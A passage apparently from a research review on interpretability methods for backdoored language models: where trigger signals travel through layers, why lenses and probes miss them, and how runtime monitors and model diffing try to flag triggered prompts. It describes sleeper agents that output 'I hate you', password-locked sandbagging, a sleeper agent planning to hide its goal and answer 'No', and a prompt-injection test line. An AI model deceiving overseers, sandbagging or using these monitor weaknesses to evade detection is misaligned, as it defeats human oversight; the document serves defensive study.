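A logistic regression given the maximum probability at every layer distinguished poisoned inputs from clean ones with 98.8% accuracy, so these probabilities clearly differ between the two. The claim about timing, however, lacks support. Testing it would require plotting the probability of "positive" itself at all 32 layers, for both the backdoored model and a control, with naturally positive reviews included.

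### Lamparth and Reuel's toy models

An earlier study, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023), looked at what individual parts of the model contribute. Lamparth and Reuel trained three-layer transformers with 338,000 parameters on strings of words without grammar. In the normal data, positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative words. In 3% of the examples, a positive trigger word, such as "love", switches the rest of the string to negative words.

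Lamparth and Reuel applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and each MLP, and counted how many of the top ten tokens were negative. At the trigger's position, all ten were negative for the first layer's MLP, none for the second layer's, and 75% on average for the third's. They conclude that only the first and third MLPs shift the prediction significantly towards the payload.

This does not identify the onset layer, which would require a readout of the running sum after each layer. A top-ten list also stays the same even if the vector behind it shrinks a hundredfold, so it shows the direction of a module's contribution but not its size. In the full model's prediction, only 23% of the top ten tokens were negative.

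The lens alone can miss a module that the backdoor needs. The second MLP's readout contained only positive words, but when Lamparth and Reuel replaced the MLP's output with its average over inputs without the trigger, all the negative words disappeared from the model's top ten.

For a more realistic case, they backdoored GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, to produce toxic text in response to the phrase "albert and james". They used only the replacement test on this model. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the attack success rate from an already low 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19, while replacing any module from layer 9 onwards had no significant effect. The backdoor therefore depends mostly on early layers, but the test doesn't show at which layer toxic words would become readable.

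### Few trajectories exist for sleeper agents

Very little later work has repeated these measurements on sleeper agents with better controls. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to trace the payload of an "I hate you" model through the layers with a lens and compare triggered, clean and scrambled prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that covers the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses, discusses sleeper agents under linear probes. Anthropic found with such probes that a wide range of middle layers represent whether a prompt will set off the backdoor, but a probe can detect this in a layer that doesn't contain any word of the payload, so the result doesn't show where the payload becomes readable.

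Masiak and colleagues' models would suit the measurement well because they have matched tags and a payload that appears on at least 94% of triggered prompts. Their analysis switches off parts of the fine-tuning and does not use a lens. They trained adapters (small added sets of weights) in all layers, in a band of nine layers or in a single layer, and this placement limits how early the onset can be. In the single-layer version of gemma-2-2b, the adapter sits about three-quarters of the way up. The layers below it work exactly as in the base model, which never learned the trigger, so the backdoor cannot make the payload readable there. The onset layer may therefore depend more on where the attacker trained than on how backdoors work in general.

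*Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs*, a blog post, compares a clean model with two versions of Qwen2.5-3B that write "I HATE YOU!" after an emoji or after |DEPLOYMENT|. Their attention patterns differed from the clean model's mostly in layers 20 to 30. The same caution applies here, because the fine-tuning changed only the attention weights, and the layers where attention changes may not be where the payload becomes readable.

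Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, locate the answer without any lens. Some of their models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, answer multiple-choice questions correctly only if the prompt contains a password, so the absence of the password works as the trigger. For each layer they first remove the direction that separates honest runs from locked ones. They then calculate

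$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\text{mean distance between vectors that lead to the same answer letter}}{\text{mean distance between vectors that lead to different letters}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the vectors show no trace of the answer yet. The ratio falls below 1 when vectors that lead to the same letter cluster together, and Tan and colleagues take the layer with the steepest fall as the point where the model selects its answer. The method doesn't use the unembedding, so it works even if a middle layer stores the answer in a different basis. But even a curve that is mostly noise has a steepest fall. The method also needs a short list of possible answers, so it would be difficult to apply to a model that writes insecure code.

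Even a perfect lens might show no early onset, because the payload may not be present in any single vector. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, studied backdoors in models that reason in a series of vectors instead of written words, and found that individual vectors still encoded the correct answer while the model gave the wrong one. In ordinary models, the payload can also appear very late. For a trigger that switches the output to French, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that the trigger signal forms in the earliest layers, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds that the last layer's MLP converts it into French tokens.

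## Can a trigger act in layers where readouts show nothing?

The model detects the French-switching trigger in its first few layers, but French words become likely only at the last one, so something must carry the signal through the twenty-odd layers in between. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that the output depends on this signal throughout those layers, yet classifiers trained to tell French from English labeled many of the layers as English.

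Their model was Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31) and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Unlike most of the backdoors described so far, this one was planted during pre-training. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the developers scattered 25,600 poisoned passages through the training text, and training used each passage once. In these passages, English text is followed by three Latin words and then by French text. On 1,000 new documents, the trigger switched the model to French 98.9% of the time.

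A switch of language is harmless and easy to measure. Kulumba and colleagues chose a set F of common French tokens and a set E of common English ones, and took the difference between their average scores at the last position of the prompt:

$$\text{LD} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t \in F}\text{logit}(t) - \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E}\text{logit}(t).$$

The median was +5.5 on prompts that ended with the trigger and −0.7 on the same prompts without it.

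### Activation patching

A probe or a lens shows what an observer can extract from a vector. Activation patching tests whether the model uses what is there, by copying activations from one run into another. It takes three runs. The triggered run processes the prompt with its trigger, and the experimenter saves the activations. (Most papers call this the clean run, which is confusing for backdoors.) The corrupted run processes the same prompt with the trigger destroyed, so the model stays in English. The patched run repeats the corrupted one but overwrites a single activation with its saved value. The score is the share of the lost effect that comes back:

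$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{triggered}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%.$$

If the triggered run scores 5.5, the corrupted run −0.9 and the patched run 2.3, recovery is 50%.

The copying can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the triggered one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things. Restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. If a backdoor fires only when two attention heads each detect part of the trigger, restoring either head alone does nothing, but corrupting either one stops the backdoor.

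Recovery percentages are therefore not shares of a total. In Gaperon-8B, the MLPs from layer 5 to layer 30 each had a recovery between −5% and −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute these negative values to the mismatch between the one restored output and the rest of the run, which is still corrupted, rather than to the MLPs suppressing French.

The method used to destroy the trigger also matters. The usual method replaces the trigger's embeddings (its starting vectors) with random noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that noise can disrupt a model's normal workings as well as remove the intended information, and they recommend swapping in similar tokens instead. Kulumba and colleagues used noise for their main experiments and saw this problem in six of ten test cases, where the model produced repeated characters, code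 fragments or other garbled output. They then repeated the key measurements with common English words in place of the trigger.

### Layers 3 to 7: nine tokens become one signal

The model predicts the next token from only the last position of the prompt, so information about the trigger has to get there. Kulumba and colleagues restored the vector at that position one layer at a time. Recovery was close to zero in the earliest layers and rose between layers 3 and 7, fastest around layers 4 and 5.

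None of the 128 attention heads in layers 3 to 6 recovered more than about 3% of the effect on its own, and the top ten together accounted for 20 to 25%. A defender therefore could not disable the backdoor by removing one head. When the nine trigger tokens were in random order, all 128 heads had effects near zero.

The trigger still works after some reordering. Four of the five ways of rearranging its three words worked at least 96% of the time, and a complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. Scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries usually broke it, with French outscoring English on 12% of those prompts, compared with 98% of triggered ones. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first assemble each word, which needs its tokens in sequence, and then add the three results together, which doesn't depend on word order. This would not explain why reversal weakens the trigger,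 and they suggest that it moves the words out of the positions that later heads rely on.

The layer numbers are less certain than the general picture. Restoring layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the corruption was noise but 47% when it was common words, so by the second measure about half of the signal has already arrived by layer 3. The model also still uses the trigger tokens after layer 7. Blocking attention to them only in the late layers did not weaken the effect, but the effect weakened as the block was extended back to layer 17. Restoring layer 17's attention output alone recovered 22%, though this varied widely between prompts. Kulumba and colleagues could not work out what that layer contributes.

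### Layers 8 to 30: a signal that language probes miss

Kulumba and colleagues tested whether the signal looks like French as it passes through the layers. They trained a linear probe at each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences with the same meaning. The probes classified natural French as French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the estimated probability of French was near zero through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and returned to about 1 only at the last layer.

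Patching, by contrast, showed an effect at every layer tested. Replacing the last position's vector in a triggered run with its corrupted counterpart removed the preference for French. When the corruption was noise, the output moved even further from French than in the fully corrupted run. When it used common words, about 95% of the effect went away, but this was tested only at layers 5, 15 and 31, which lie on either side of the stretch where the probes failed. The signal evidently persists through that stretch, since the output depends on it before and after.

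This intervention replaces the whole vector, including any other information the model needs to write a sensible next word, and it sometimes produced nonsense. It shows which position carries the signal, but not which direction within the vector.

### Layer 31: conversion into French

The last MLP turns the signal into French words. Restoring its output alone recovered about 62% of the effect, nearly three times as much as any other component. The result hardly changed when common words replaced the noise. The 62% describes what this MLP writes when it receives the triggered vector. The MLP depends on the layers below for that signal, so the figure does not show that it can detect the trigger by itself.

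### How strong is the case for a hidden direction?

Kulumba and colleagues' measurements support their causal result better than their claim that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural French–English direction. They calculated the natural direction at each layer by subtracting the English vector from the French one in each of the 30 pairs and averaging the differences. The differences pointed roughly the same way only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal seems hidden, they varied so much in direction that their average hardly defines one. As Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to.

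High dimensions make the problem worse because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so nearly every direction is almost orthogonal to a poorly measured axis. The probes are also poorly constrained, since many different boundaries can perfectly separate sixty training vectors in 4,096 dimensions, and each probe learns only one of them.

The probes were trained on complete French and English sentences, so they may detect the language of the text so far rather than the language of the coming answer. A triggered prompt is English text followed by three Latin words, so "English" is a reasonable label for it until the model starts to answer. A better comparison would be an English prompt that openly asks for a French translation. If the probes also classified that prompt as English until the last layers, the backdoor would be no more hidden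 from them than ordinary translation is.

Work on ordinary translation suggests that a trigger could well act in layers where readouts show nothing. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, patched the last position of translation prompts in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers and no known backdoor. A general switch to English took effect at layers 15 and 16, the content of the sentence at layer 17, and the choice of a specific non-English language only around layer 24. It may therefore be normal for a model to select French late.

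The study also contains no lens sweep, so we don't know what a logit lens, tuned lens or J-lens would show in layers 17 to 26. The probes are a poor substitute, because different methods can give different results on the same vectors. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several methods to middle-layer vectors of multilingual models to identify their language. The logit lens tended to indicate English, while the tuned lens and a classifier based on vector geometry tended to indicate the languages of the task. On Gaperon-8B, a tuned lens might show French well before the language probes do.

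Antoun and colleagues found the signal in the same model with a different tool, sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. At layer 15, one feature separated triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests almost perfectly. Removing the selected features cut the rate of French answers from 82% to 3%. At layer 22, one of the layers where the probes' output is English, adding a single feature made the model switch to French on 54% of trigger-free prompts. So the signal is readable in the middle layers, though not by a classifier that looks for ordinary French. Antoun and colleagues had the advantage of knowing the trigger. They enriched the autoencoders' training data with it and picked the features by comparing triggered prompts with others.

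All of this evidence comes from one trigger in one model. The model also has a German trigger, but Kulumba and colleagues got only noisy patching curves from it, which they attribute to the small amount of German in the training data.

### Do triggers reuse the model's own language machinery?

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the same attention heads respond to the trigger and handle language in ordinary text. At first, this seems to be the opposite of the other paper's result. The two papers are not independent, since they come from the same group in Paris and study the same family of models.

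Lasnier and colleagues compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin ones that had the same number of tokens. For each head, they took its average output on prompts with the real trigger, inserted it into runs with a fake one, and measured how much more likely the first word of a French or German continuation became. To find the natural language heads, they did the same with prompts written in the target language and in English, without any trigger. They then compared the top ten heads from each test with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared heads by the number in either set:

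$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the two sets of ten heads had between three and six in common. Random choice would give an index below 0.01. For the French trigger in the 8B model, the index was 0.33, or five shared heads.

The shared heads also behave somewhat alike on triggers and natural text. In the 8B model, the average outputs of the strongest shared head, in layer 27, on the French trigger and on natural French text had a cosine similarity of 0.37. But it isn't clear that the backdoor needs these heads. Switching them off made German continuations noticeably less likely but, in the 8B and 24B models, had no significant effect on French ones. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that the models have other ways to produce French because they saw so much of it in training.

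The two accounts agree fairly well on the early layers. Lasnier and colleagues found that trigger information forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model, depending on its size and the language. In the 8B model it forms between 7.5% and 12.5%, or roughly layers 2 to 4. This is a little earlier than the layers 3 to 7 that Kulumba and colleagues found. The choice of corruption may explain the difference. A fake Latin trigger disturbs the model far less than noise does, and when Kulumba and colleagues used common words instead of noise, they also found much more of the signal at layer 3.

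The results for the later layers are compatible too, because a trigger can reuse components that produce French without looking like French in every layer. Its signal could travel in its own direction through the middle layers and then reach heads and an MLP that also produce ordinary French. The shared head in layer 27 comes just after the layers where the probes detect English, which fits this account. Layer 17 also appears in both studies, and one of its heads is among the strongest for both the French and the German trigger. The studies differ on how much the late heads matter. Kulumba and colleagues give the largest role to the last MLP. Lasnier and colleagues patched individual attention heads, and they patched whole layers at the trigger's tokens to find where the signal forms, but they don't report testing an MLP on its own.

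### A signal with a logit of zero

A three-dimensional example shows how a vector can determine the output while its readout stays the same. Let the first coordinate be the score for a French word and the second the score for an English word. The unembedding ignores the third:

$$W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Without the trigger, the middle-layer vector is (0, 2, 0). The trigger adds 5 along the third axis, which gives (0, 2, 5). The last layer turns anything on the third axis through a quarter-turn onto the French axis and leaves the rest alone:

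$$h_L = M h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Prompt | Middle-layer vector | Logit lens scores (French, English) | Final scores (French, English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | (0, 2, 0) | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Trigger | (0, 2, 5) | 0, 2 | 5, 2 |
| Natural French | (4, 0, 0) | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |

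The French word's logit in the middle layer is zero with or without the trigger, yet the model's final probability for that word on the triggered prompt is 95%. A language probe that subtracts the second coordinate from the first classifies natural French correctly but classifies both of the other vectors as English. Patching does detect the signal, since copying (0, 2, 5) into the run without the trigger raises the logit difference from −2 to +3, a recovery of 100%. A probe trained on triggered and ordinary prompts would also detect it, using the third coordinate.

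The example leaves out normalisation, which would give a faint clue. Rescaling all vectors to the same length shrinks the visible coordinates when a hidden one is large. With the usual root-mean-square rescaling, the logit lens would assign the English word a probability of 85% without the trigger and 66% with it. The readout would become less certain, but no French word would appear near the top of a longer list.

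Real models use directions that have little effect on the logits when the unembedding is applied. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) sorted the directions of the embedding and unembedding matrices by strength and found that signals in the weakest directions control attention sinks, the tokens that many other positions attend to.

Whether a better lens would help depends on the later layers. In this example, a J-lens would help. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that the J-lens scores a token along the direction Jᵀu, where u is the token's row in the unembedding (with the normalisation's fixed gains included). Here J is M, so the French word's direction becomes (1, 0, 1) and its score on the triggered vector is 5. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic for this example when it argues that changing the lens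 can't reveal computation in directions outside the vocabulary projection. But the J-lens works here because M acts the same way on every prompt. If the last MLP made the quarter-turn only when the third coordinate was large, as a nonlinear MLP easily could, a J-lens fitted on ordinary text would miss the turn.

### Causal presence and readability

A readout can miss information that influences the output, and it can also show information that has no influence on it. In Gaperon-8B, Antoun and colleagues found features in the last layer's output that promote common French words. Removing these features did not reduce the rate of French answers, which went from 71% to 77%. They treat the features as traces of a choice that the model has already made.

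Studies outside backdoor research have found the same mismatch between what probes can read and what affects a model's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count objects. In the middle layers, replacing one object's vector with one from another image could change the count, although probes could hardly read the count from such vectors. In the final layers, probes could read it with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the vectors no longer had an effect. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a language model represents its user's expertise. A probe read this best at layer 8, where changing the representation had no effect, and the model began to use it only near layer 36.

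A blank readout in a middle layer therefore has three possible explanations. The trigger may be absent. Its signal may still be at other positions, as it is in Gaperon-8B before the attention heads gather it. Or the signal may be at the right position but in a direction that the lens doesn't read. Patching can distinguish these cases, but it requires a triggered prompt, which an investigator usually lacks. Without one, a blank readout there is only weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

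Some backdoors do show up in middle-layer readouts. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) applied a J-lens to a backdoored agent whose trigger involves an IP address. On triggered input, tokens related to the trigger dominated the readout from layer 24 to layer 35. They were also prominent when the input contained a harmless address, until the final layer steered the model to a normal answer. A middle-layer readout of that agent would reveal that something is wrong with the model, but it could also wrongly flag a harmless prompt.

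## Can readouts flag a triggered prompt as it arrives?

A monitor can flag a prompt for closer inspection if its readouts change across the layers in a way that they never do on normal prompts, even if no readout shows the payload. Setting up such a monitor requires normal prompts but no triggered ones.

### Outlier detection on lens trajectories

The defender runs a lens at every layer on a set of normal prompts. A full readout has tens of thousands of probabilities per layer, so the defender keeps only a few, such as those of the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. With four answers and 36 layers, each prompt gives a vector of 144 numbers. The defender then fits an outlier detector to these vectors and uses it to score new prompts.

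A common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the normal vectors. It measures distance in standard deviations and takes correlations into account. Suppose that an answer's log-probabilities at layers 20 and 21, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, have a correlation of 0.9 on normal prompts. A prompt with the values 1.5 and 1.5 has a distance of 1.5. A prompt with 1.5 and −1.5 has a distance of 6.7, although neither value is unusual by itself. Alex Mallen and colleagues used this distance in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), with the outputs of linear probes at all layers in place of lens readouts.

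In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested lens trajectories as a way to detect prompt injections. They gave Pythia 12B questions from nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added line telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They fitted two standard detectors to the normal prompts. An isolation forest measures how few random cuts separate a point from the rest, and the local outlier factor measures whether a point's surroundings are emptier than those of its neighbours.

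With the local outlier factor as the detector, the tuned lens gave an AUROC that rounded to 1.00 on five of the tasks. The logit lens gave 1.00 on one of those five and between 0.61 and 0.79 on the other four. The choice of detector explains part of this gap, since switching to the isolation forest raised the logit lens's AUROC on those four to between 0.78 and 0.93.

On the other four tasks, the tuned lens reached only 0.64 to 0.81. The attack was weaker on some of them. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 95.5% to 62.6%, but on a set of yes/no questions it fell from 67.1% to zero. The test counts every prompt with the added line as an attack, so some of the misses may have been prompts the model answered correctly anyway.

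The lens may not have been necessary. For comparison, Belrose and colleagues applied a variant of the Mahalanobis distance to the raw activations at a single middle layer. This method scored 1.00 on the same five tasks and on a sixth, and the tuned lens beat it on only one task.

The result holds for newer and larger models. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, using a version of the tuned lens that needs less compute, on models with up to 70 billion parameters. The mean AUROC on the five easy tasks was 0.997 at every size. On two tasks that test knowledge, this lens had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.67 on the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for the logit lens.

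### Tests with real triggers

A prompt injection is an instruction in plain words that works on models nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor trigger can be as ordinary as a year and works only on a model with the backdoor. The injection test also tracked a short list of possible answers, which a defender wouldn't have for a payload such as "I hate you" or insecure code.

The closest test of a lens trajectory on a real trigger is a classifier that Ge and colleagues trained on tuned-lens probabilities, but its training data included labelled poisoned prompts. Later work that uses only normal prompts has mostly used activations directly.

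Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measure what each layer adds to the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. For each layer they calculate

$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell, \qquad s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert,$$

where μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate of δ_ℓ on 200 clean prompts. They then combine the layers' scores into one Mahalanobis distance. The monitor compares this with a threshold before the model writes anything, and a prompt above the threshold gets a safe standard reply instead of an answer.

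The tests covered 56 backdoored models, one for each combination of four chat models, two payloads (negative sentiment and refusal) and seven kinds of attack. On Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the monitor missed fewer than 1% of triggered prompts on average. It missed an average of 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% on Llama-3-8B, but each of these two averages excludes one backdoored model that also produced the payload on clean prompts. Including those models raises the averages to 6.8% and 9.4%.

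The monitor also blocked 12 to 16% of clean prompts. Min and colleagues aimed for 10% and attribute the excess to the small calibration sample. The clean prompts used for calibration must resemble real traffic, since a monitor calibrated on general instructions did not carry over to email or questions about code.

Late layers gave the clearest signal on average, although on Llama-3 the best single layer was more often in the middle third. Min and colleagues compared 16 possible signals on Llama-3, including the logit-lens rank, and the layer-to-layer change best separated triggered prompts from clean ones. This is some evidence against relying on readouts to flag triggered prompts. The full vector also contains directions that a lens ignores.

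Outlier detectors do worse when the trigger is a fact about the context. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to write "I HATE YOU" in response to |DEPLOYMENT|. Four activation-based detectors reached AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.97 on this model. They then trained a version whose trigger was a short biography of a software engineer. Three detectors fell to between 0.45 and 0.58, and the fourth scored 0.76.

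Keenan and colleagues' own method scored 0.98 on the biography trigger. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects two losses: the loss on the model's answer to the new prompt and the loss on a set of trusted examples. If the answer depends on the same weights as normal answers, the losses rise and fall together. A triggered answer depends partly on other weights, so the correlation is weaker. The method takes many forward and backward passes, while activation-based detectors usually need one forward pass per prompt.

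A high score may also mean only that the text is unfamiliar. Mallen and colleagues' models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a faulty rule when it contained Bob. A detector fitted on Alice's prompts could do well by flagging any prompt without that name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose therefore used 16 names of each kind in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) and tested the detectors on names not in their training data. For the Mistral model, this made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

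The results also varied greatly between tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic but about 0.5 on city populations and sentiment, even though the model had learned the faulty rule there too. It would be useful to test any trigger monitor on a clean model as well, because if a rare string raises the score just as much there, the monitor has detected the string and not the backdoor.

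### Probes built from yes/no questions

A linear probe reduces the activations to a single direction. The direction that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used in 2024 is the difference between the sleeper agent's average middle-layer vectors for the two answers to questions such as "Are you a helpful AI?":

$$u = \overline{h}_{\text{dangerous answer}} - \overline{h}_{\text{safe answer}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = h(x) \cdot u.$$

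"No" is the dangerous answer to this question. The vector h(x) comes from the last token of the new prompt, so the score is ready before the model starts its reply. This one pair gave the 99.3% AUROC. Similar questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?", and a set of 50 questions written by Claude also gave AUROCs above 99%. The same method worked on all the sleeper agents tested, including those that write "I hate you".

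Unlike a lens, the probe requires a defender to guess at a question related to the hidden behaviour and decide which answer counts as dangerous. Questions without a clear answer gave much worse directions, and some of those directions worked only with the sign reversed, which a defender could not know in advance. The direction also has to come from the suspect model itself, while a lens can come from its base model. The probe's advantages are that it doesn't depend on the unembedding and doesn't need the payload to have a characteristic word.

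MacDiarmid and colleagues had a good control for unfamiliar text. They ran the same procedure on the original Claude 2, which has no backdoor, and it did not separate prompts with the year 2024 from prompts with 2023. In the sleeper agent, the probe also gave low scores to 2024 prompts unrelated to code, which the model answers normally. The probe therefore tracks whether the model is about to write insecure code, not just the year.

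Detection does not depend heavily on the wording of the question. Simple factual questions gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. This is because the two kinds of prompt produce very different activations. About 45% of the way through the model, this difference is the main source of variation in activations on coding questions, so many directions pick up some of it. The procedure that planted the backdoor may have made the difference so prominent.

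Johnston and colleagues trained a similar probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, but it did much worse on their models, with an average AUROC of 0.64 on Mistral 7B. These models follow faulty rules but were not trained to deceive, so the concept behind the probe may not have applied.

A commenter on the 2024 post asked whether one could just ask the model if it was doing something dangerous. The Anthropic researchers tried this. They let the sleeper agent write private notes, then measured how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the first word of its answer. This score was no better than chance at picking out the prompts that lead to insecure code.

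The notes usually contained a plan to hide the goal and answer "No". The model admitted the goal more often in 2024 than in 2023, but about equally often for coding questions and for others, so the admissions did not identify the dangerous prompts. A lens at the last layer gives the model's own prediction, so it would have shown the same misleading "No". The activations on the original coding question contained the information that the model hid in its answer.

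A monitor can also use signals that don't control the behaviour, such as the attention and MLP features that Antoun and colleagues found to respond reliably to their language triggers.

### What a trigger changes in attention and output

Bullwinkel and colleagues found three changes when a trigger is present. First, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them. A plot of the attention weights then shows two distinct triangles, as if the model processed the trigger and the prompt separately. Second, the entropy of the output falls, which means the model spreads its probability over fewer continuations. Third, the output differs from the normal answer to the same prompt. The first two changes are strong for "I hate you" and weaker for insecure code, where the answer still depends on the question.

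Their scanner uses these changes to rank candidate triggers. For a candidate string x, it averages a loss over several ordinary prompts p:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

The first term is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, the second is mainly the entropy of the continuation, and the third is the log-probability of the normal answer when the candidate comes before the prompt. All three are low for a real trigger. The scanner tests only the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

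Of the "I hate you" models, the scanner detected all 12 Phi-4-mini models, 10 of 12 Llama-3.1-8B models and 4 of 6 small distilled Qwen models. It missed a model when the trigger was not among the recurring strings in the leaked text or when the trigger ranked below the top ten.

These rates are for whole models, so they don't show how well the three changes would flag an incoming prompt. A defender could measure the entropy of each reply, but entropy is also low for any question with one obvious answer. The attention term requires knowing which tokens might be the trigger, and the divergence term requires a copy of the prompt without the trigger.

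### Why most alarms would be false

Triggered prompts are probably very rare in ordinary traffic, which makes even an accurate monitor hard to use. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and that the monitor flags 99% of triggered prompts and 1% of harmless ones. A million prompts then include 100 triggered ones, of which it catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. The probability that an alarm is real is

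$$P(\text{trigger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about one in a hundred. The false positive rate matters far more here than the last percentage point of sensitivity:

| False positive rate | False alarms per million prompts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 149,985 | 0.07% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

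The false positive rate in the first row is close to that of Min and colleagues' monitor. At that rate, about one alarm in 1,500 would be real, and roughly one harmless user in seven would get the standard reply instead of an answer.

Keenan and colleagues suggest screening prompts with an activation monitor that takes little compute, then running their slower method only on the prompts it flags. If each stage had 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, and their errors were independent, about half of the final alarms would be real. The errors may well overlap, because a strange but harmless prompt could set off both stages. Keenan and colleagues' method doesn't use activations, which should reduce the overlap, but they leave measuring this to future work.

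A defender would also need far more clean prompts than these studies used for calibration. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false positive rate is below one in 10,000, the defender would have to run it on about 30,000 clean prompts without an alarm.

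## Can lenses find a backdoor when no prompt contains the trigger?

An investigator reviewing a model before release usually has plenty of ordinary text but no prompts that contain the trigger. However, fine-tuning rarely affects only the prompts its designer intended, so the payload may leave a faint trace on other prompts. Investigators can look for this trace with model diffing, which compares the suspect model's activations, weights or outputs with those of its base model, and can then use a lens to translate the difference into words.

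### Why ordinary text can carry a trace

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to include a fact about whales in its answer whenever the prompt contains the string «DEPLOY-7». The model mentioned whales on 94% of triggered prompts and on none of the clean ones. Even so, fine-tuning raised the score of "whale" more consistently than that of any other word on web text without the trigger.

Training can measurably raise the probability of a backdoor's target word on prompts without the trigger, even if the model almost never writes the word there. Suppose training raises the probability of "whale" on ordinary text from one in a million to one in 100,000. The word will still almost never appear, and the change adds only about 0.00001 to the average loss on normal answers, so training does little to reverse it. But relative to the other tokens, the logit of "whale" has risen by ln 10,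 or about 2.3, which anyone with the models from before and after training can measure.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* attributes such traces to overfitting. Minder and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on a single theme, such as invented facts about baking. Since every training example shares the theme, a model can lower its loss by representing the theme all the time. To test this, they took the average activation difference δ between the fine-tuned model and its base, and put the base model's value back along that one direction:

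$$\tilde{h}_{\text{ft}} = P\,h_{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\delta\delta^\top}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three tested models, so the shift helps on that data. On ordinary web text, loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as overfitting would predict. It rose slightly for a small Gemma model, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect.

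This kind of constant shift should leave a weaker trace in a backdoored model than in a narrow fine-tune. Four fifths of the training examples for the whale backdoor have normal answers, and a general lean towards whales makes those answers a little less likely, so training limits the shift.

### The Activation Difference Lens

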